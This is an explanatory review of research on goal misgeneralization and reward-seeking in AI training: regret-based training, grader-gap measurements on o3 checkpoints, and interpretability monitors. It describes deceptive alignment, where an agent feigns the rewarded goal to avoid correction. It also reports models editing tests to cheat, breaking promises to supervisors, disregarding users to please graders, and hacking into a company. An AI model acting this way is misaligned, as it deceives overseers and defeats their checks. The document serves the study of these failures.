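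Abdel Sadek and colleagues work out when a situation can be present in training and still have too little effect. They call each version of a game a level. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal. In a *distinguishing* level, some policy that is best for the proxy scores more than a fixed amount C below the best possible score on the true goal. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment; all other levels are non-distinguishing. Scores on the true goal run from 0 to 1, and training stops at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best.

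Their first theorem is about ordinary training, which maximizes the average score. If α ≤ ε, there is a policy that

- scores within ε of the best in training,
- is optimal for the proxy in deployment, and
- scores more than βC below the best on the true goal in deployment.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy in every level. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, which is within the tolerance.

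Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in a maze and scores 1 for reaching it. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training levels and elsewhere in the other 1%, and training may stop once the mouse's average score is within 2% of the best possible score, which is 1. A mouse that always goes to the corner and stays there averages 0.99, so training may stop there. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of the levels in deployment, the same mouse averages 0.10.

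Raising the share of distinguishing levels to 3% would rule out this mouse, whose shortfall would be 0.03. It would not rule out a mouse that ignores the cheese in two thirds of those levels, which would lose only 0.02 in training but 0.60 in deployment if it behaved the same way there. The theorem establishes that training could return such policies, but not that it will.

### Training against the worst case

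The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study replaces the average with the worst case. They measure a policy's *regret* in a level L, which is how far it falls short of the best possible score there:

G(π; L) = max over π′ of V(π′; L) − V(π; L),

where V(π; L) is the average score of policy π in level L. An adversary, which is another algorithm, chooses the levels in which the current policy's regret is greatest, and training tries to make that regret as small as possible. This is *minimax regret*.

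Regret is a better guide for the adversary than a low score. In a maze where walls surround the cheese, every policy scores 0, so an adversary looking for low scores would keep choosing that maze and the mouse would learn nothing. The mouse's regret in that maze is zero, because no policy could have done better.

By the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also scores within ε of the best in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. Since the policy can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε under any mix the adversary could choose, including the deployment mix.

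The mouse that goes to the corner has a regret of 1 in any maze with the cheese elsewhere, so a tolerance of 2% excludes it, however rare such mazes are. The tolerance also excludes a mouse that ignores the cheese in only some of these mazes, and nobody has to know in advance what the proxy is. But the guarantee covers only the levels available to the adversary, so it does not exclude a proxy that leads to the right behaviour in all of them.

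### Results in three games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three small grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training, agents in two of the games (cheese in the corner and a version of keys and chests) needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the true goal. In the third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish and the proxy was to reach the dish, 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore does not apply to every game.

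Their regret-based methods store levels where the agent's estimated regret is high and train on them more often. The more advanced method also edits stored levels to produce similar ones. With the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods worked at 1%, and some worked at much smaller shares. The most successful combination was the editing method with exact regret, which a purpose-built algorithm calculated by solving each level. This combination performed well in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

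Such an algorithm is rarely available outside toy problems. The practical estimate subtracts the agent's current average score in a level from the best score it has ever achieved there. With this estimate, the editing method did worse than ordinary training in keys and chests. Suppose a level contains three chests, and the agent now opens one each time and has never opened more. The estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although the agent leaves two chests unopened. Chests were scarce in exactly the levels that separated the goals, so agents seldom got a high score by chance.

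Even where the methods worked, when the researchers moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, some of the trained mice still failed to go for it at certain positions.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues state two assumptions behind the approach. The first is that developers can train the agent in distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them, for instance in a simulator. In the main experiments, the editing method could copy such levels but not create the first one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, training succeeded even though none of the original levels were distinguishing. The second assumption is that the reward is correct in these levels. Reward functions are most likely to contain mistakes in rare and unusual cases, and if one does, a search for high regret would train the mistake into the agent.

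### When the new situations come without rewards

*Concept extrapolation* is meant to avoid the second assumption. Armstrong and colleagues gave a CoinRun agent images from the opening steps of 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any rewards. Their algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person can then choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, against 59.13% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check, and it still requires data from the new situations before it can produce candidates.

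Another option is to let the agent ask for help during deployment. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, had a CoinRun agent hand control to an expert whenever it was unsure of its next move. This improved its results, but the agent mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had already passed the coin. Asking when it detected an unusual image worked better than asking when it was unsure, but no method did better than asking at random moments.

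To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The helper that received the raw image called in 11.4% of steps when the coin was in view and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the image. It called less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and had apparently learned to call near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably doesn't represent the coin at all. The agent didn't need to represent the coin during training because the coin was always next to the wall, and an agent that doesn't represent the coin would not hesitate when running past it.

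## Objectives that agree with the reward wherever behaviour is graded

Moving the coin exposes an agent that has learned to run right, because running right then earns fewer points, but it would not expose an agent that works out what earns points and does that. This second agent gets the coin wherever it is, so its regret is zero in every level an adversary could choose. Any situation added to training is also scored, so the agent pursues the score there too. If it misjudges what earns points, training corrects that belief and can leave the objective unchanged.

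The difference between pursuing the door and pursuing good grades matters once nobody is grading. An ungraded maze still has a door to reach, but the objective "whatever the grader rewards" no longer favours any action there. The difference also matters where the grader makes mistakes. Those mistakes are partly a problem of outer alignment, but an agent that pursues good grades also has a reason to look for mistakes that never came up in training.

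### Knowing the base objective without adopting it

Hubinger and colleagues described two ways for information about the base objective to enter a mesa-optimizer. In *internalization*, training adjusts the mesa-objective until it matches the base objective. In *modelling*, the information becomes part of the mesa-optimizer's model of the world. For example, a language model trained on text about how developers train AI systems may represent what they reward without having it as its own objective. It will still score well if using that information serves the objective it does have.

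In *deceptive alignment*, an agent pursues the rewarded goal during training so that training won't change its own objective. The 2019 paper's example is an agent on a grid whose objective is to reach A, while training rewards it for reaching B. There are five episodes, and training covers the first two. If the agent goes to A in the first episode, training changes its objective and it goes to B in the other four, so it reaches A only once. If it goes to B until training ends, it keeps its objective and can go to A in the remaining three.

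This plan makes sense only for an agent that cares about later episodes, knows that training may change it, has some idea of what training rewards, and expects training to end. An agent that cared only about the current episode would go straight to A, and training would correct it.

A model might also want good grades for their own sake. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers both this motive and a deceptively aligned model's, because the two lead to the same behaviour while a grader is present. Without a grader, a deceptively aligned model would pursue its own objective, such as reaching A. A model that wants good grades for their own sake is harder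 to predict. It might imagine a grader and carry on as before, or try to take control of the grading. The LessWrong post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* notes that nobody can currently tell the two motives apart in a real model.

Reward-seeking also differs from *reward hacking*, which means scoring well through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives an example of each without the other. A boat in a video game that spins in circles to collect points is hacking its reward but has no concept of a grader. A coding model that could fake a test result but refrains because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

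### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Models sometimes write down their reasoning about graders. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues picked out, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of metadata showed that a grader rewarded even ones. The model decided to disregard the user. But a model can also act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt doesn't solve this, because a capable model may recognize the test and do what it thinks the testers want.

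The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what a grader rewards but never how an AI responds, so that the model could not simply imitate the response. Each set of beliefs about one party took about 4,600 documents.

A model's response to a single new belief would be hard to interpret. If a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact Python syntax for building lists) and starts to write more of them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and wrote them.

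So Højmark and colleagues set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader G rewards a feature f while another party D, such as users, prefers the opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. The *grader gap* is

gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f),

where R is the share of valid outputs that have feature f. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is then 60 points in the grader's favor. A model that sided with the users would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero. A feature already present in 98% of programs can rise by only 2 points, so for averages across features the researchers replace each rate R with its log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)).

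### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They used three features of coding style with no right answer, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. They retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of the six pairs of parties, three features and two directions.

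Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints against all three other parties. The gaps between pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to beliefs about authorities in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two. The researchers concluded that the rise did not come from later checkpoints absorbing the documents better, or from their recalling the documents more often because they reason for longer.

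They then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it cannot finish its task without that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
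|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to this 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty almost stopped the promise-breaking, even though in the same documents OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises than before under both sets of beliefs, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty. In a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, the two sets of beliefs also produced a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

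### Checking the measure

A gap in the grader's favor could result from a quirk of the documents. To check, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader, for instance, favored the grader over users by 81 points in its use of comprehensions. On the other three tests, however, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to gpt-oss-120b's existing tendency to favor the grader, and they note that the training did move the gaps towards users.

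They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The average grader gap for comprehensions was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood had independently formed the impression that Kimi learned to seek reward less strongly than gpt-oss-120b did. The documents did not mention the cheats these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

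The evidence for a rise during ordinary reinforcement learning still comes from a single run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the rise by applying the method to Olmo 3, but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks.

Scale may explain the difference. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as gpt-oss-120b, and a smaller model may be less able to work out what a grader rewards. The technique also differed, since vigji trained *adapters*, small sets of added parameters, whereas Højmark and colleagues retrained the o3 checkpoints in full. Adapters alone can't be the explanation, because the method worked with adapters on gpt-oss-120b. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training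 recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model may come from a poor set-up, not an absence of reward-seeking. The Olmo result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning can leave reward-seeking unchanged, and it gives some reason not to generalize from o3.

Meinke thinks models now become reward-seekers fairly consistently. He cites an incident in which models hacked into the company Hugging Face, something training had surely never rewarded, and attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores. But a model determined to finish its task by any means might have done the same without caring about a grader.

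### Why variety may favor reward-seeking

Varied training works against proxies such as "go right", but it may help this one. Meinke's *Physics of RL* explores the idea with a toy model. In each environment, the expected reward is

R = p·s + (1 − p)·l,

where p is the probability that the AI reasons about reward, s is its average reward when it does so, and l is its average reward when it doesn't. Meinke calls l the *local skill*, because it consists of habits suited to one environment. If s is greater than l, training raises p. Training also improves the local skill, however, and once l has caught up with s there is no more pressure to raise p.

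Suppose p starts at 0.001, s at 0.6 and l at 0.4, and training adjusts the log-odds of each by following the gradient of R. The gradient for p is p(1 − p)(s − l), or about 0.0002. The gradient for l is (1 − p)·l(1 − l), or about 0.24, which is 1,200 times as large. So in a single environment, the local skill catches up while reasoning about reward is still rare.

Suppose there are 1,200 such environments, and the habit of reasoning about reward carries over fully between them, while local skills don't carry over at all. The 1,200 small pushes on p then together equal the push on each local skill. If p starts ten times lower, reaching that total takes 12,000 environments. In Meinke's simulations, the number of environments at which reward-seeking wins rises as its starting probability falls, roughly along a straight line on a log-log plot.

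The result depends on the assumption that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills do. Meinke calls several of the model's simplifications unrealistic, including the division of all attempts into two kinds, and he has not tested it on a language model. The model also omits an important competitor, a disposition to do what the user asked, which would transfer between environments too and which variety might favor just as much. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that training could favor equally, and it is far from certain that any of them will arise. One reason is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that an exploit is acceptable, so the model can score well without going against their wishes. Højmark and colleagues regard this as only a partial remedy.

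Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents a more general framework, *trait selection decomposition*. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it in several reinforcement learning set-ups. It predicts that training on more varied environments with the same amount of compute favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. With a fixed budget, adding environments leaves fewer attempts for each one. If 10,000 attempts are spread evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can be practiced in 1,000 attempts. If they are spread over 1,000 environments, the trick can be practiced in only 10, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be practiced in all 10,000.

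*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a similar kind of accounting inside a model, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E[w·Δs].

Here s is the level of a trait in an output, rather than a reward, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability. The covariance measures selection, and the other term measures changes in the trait within the same output. If 10% of outputs have a trait, and training multiplies their probability by 1.18 and the probability of the others by 0.98, selection alone raises the share to 11.8%.

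The experimenters trained a language model on school mathematics problems and tracked features of its internal activity. In one test they held each output's features fixed, so only selection could change a feature's average. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether that average rose or fell, but the size and course of the change varied. The equation described the changes accurately, but the experiment did not test the prediction about reward-seeking, because the features had no labels and the experimenters did not vary the number of environments.

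### Shaping what the model is inclined to learn

If no reward can separate the objectives, developers can try to make the intended one easier to learn. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026). They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though it had been trained to give advice and not to face the dilemmas itself. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how Claude should act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

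That contrast would be expected if reasons influence which objective a model learns while examples of correct answers mostly teach the answers. But a reward-seeker could also learn that graders like principled behaviour and then do well in both the test and the audits. Højmark and colleagues worry that alignment training may only update such a model's beliefs about what graders reward. Applying their measure before and after training on reasons would be a more direct test, because it would show whether the model still behaved well when it believed the grader rewarded something else.

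The timing of such training may matter. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how a model's dispositions before reinforcement learning affect what reinforcement learning strengthens, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. In Meinke's toy model, early training that made reasoning about reward ten times rarer would protect the model only until developers used about ten times as many environments.

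Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Looking inside the model

The agent whose internal objective was button presses and the one whose internal objective was lamp flashes scored the same. Someone who could read those objectives could choose between the agents without testing them in a new room. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues considered this way of selecting models out of reach.

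Researchers can now detect some of a model's internal activity related to grading. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on two Claude models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. Claude Fable 5's internal representations differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were not, and the difference grew during training. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

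This does not yet identify the model's objective. A model that has internalized the base objective may also know about its grader and use that knowledge, for example to format an answer correctly. To identify a reward-seeker, a monitor would have to show what the model would do if its grader rewarded behaviour its developers did not want.

According to Lindsey, a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to get. Anthropic's interpretability team has had more success translating internal activity into text, and the company already runs monitors based on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough as a primary line of defense.

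Penalizing whatever a monitor flags during training favors models without the fault it looks for, but also models whose fault it misses. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for monitors that read a model's outputs. When a monitor detects a hack, the method confines what the model learns from that episode to a designated set of parameters, which the researchers remove after training. In small models with simple monitors, this prevented even some hacks that the monitors could not detect, and the models still learned the intended task. However, the method needs some hacks to detect, and there is nothing to flag when a model decides against a hack because a grader would catch it.
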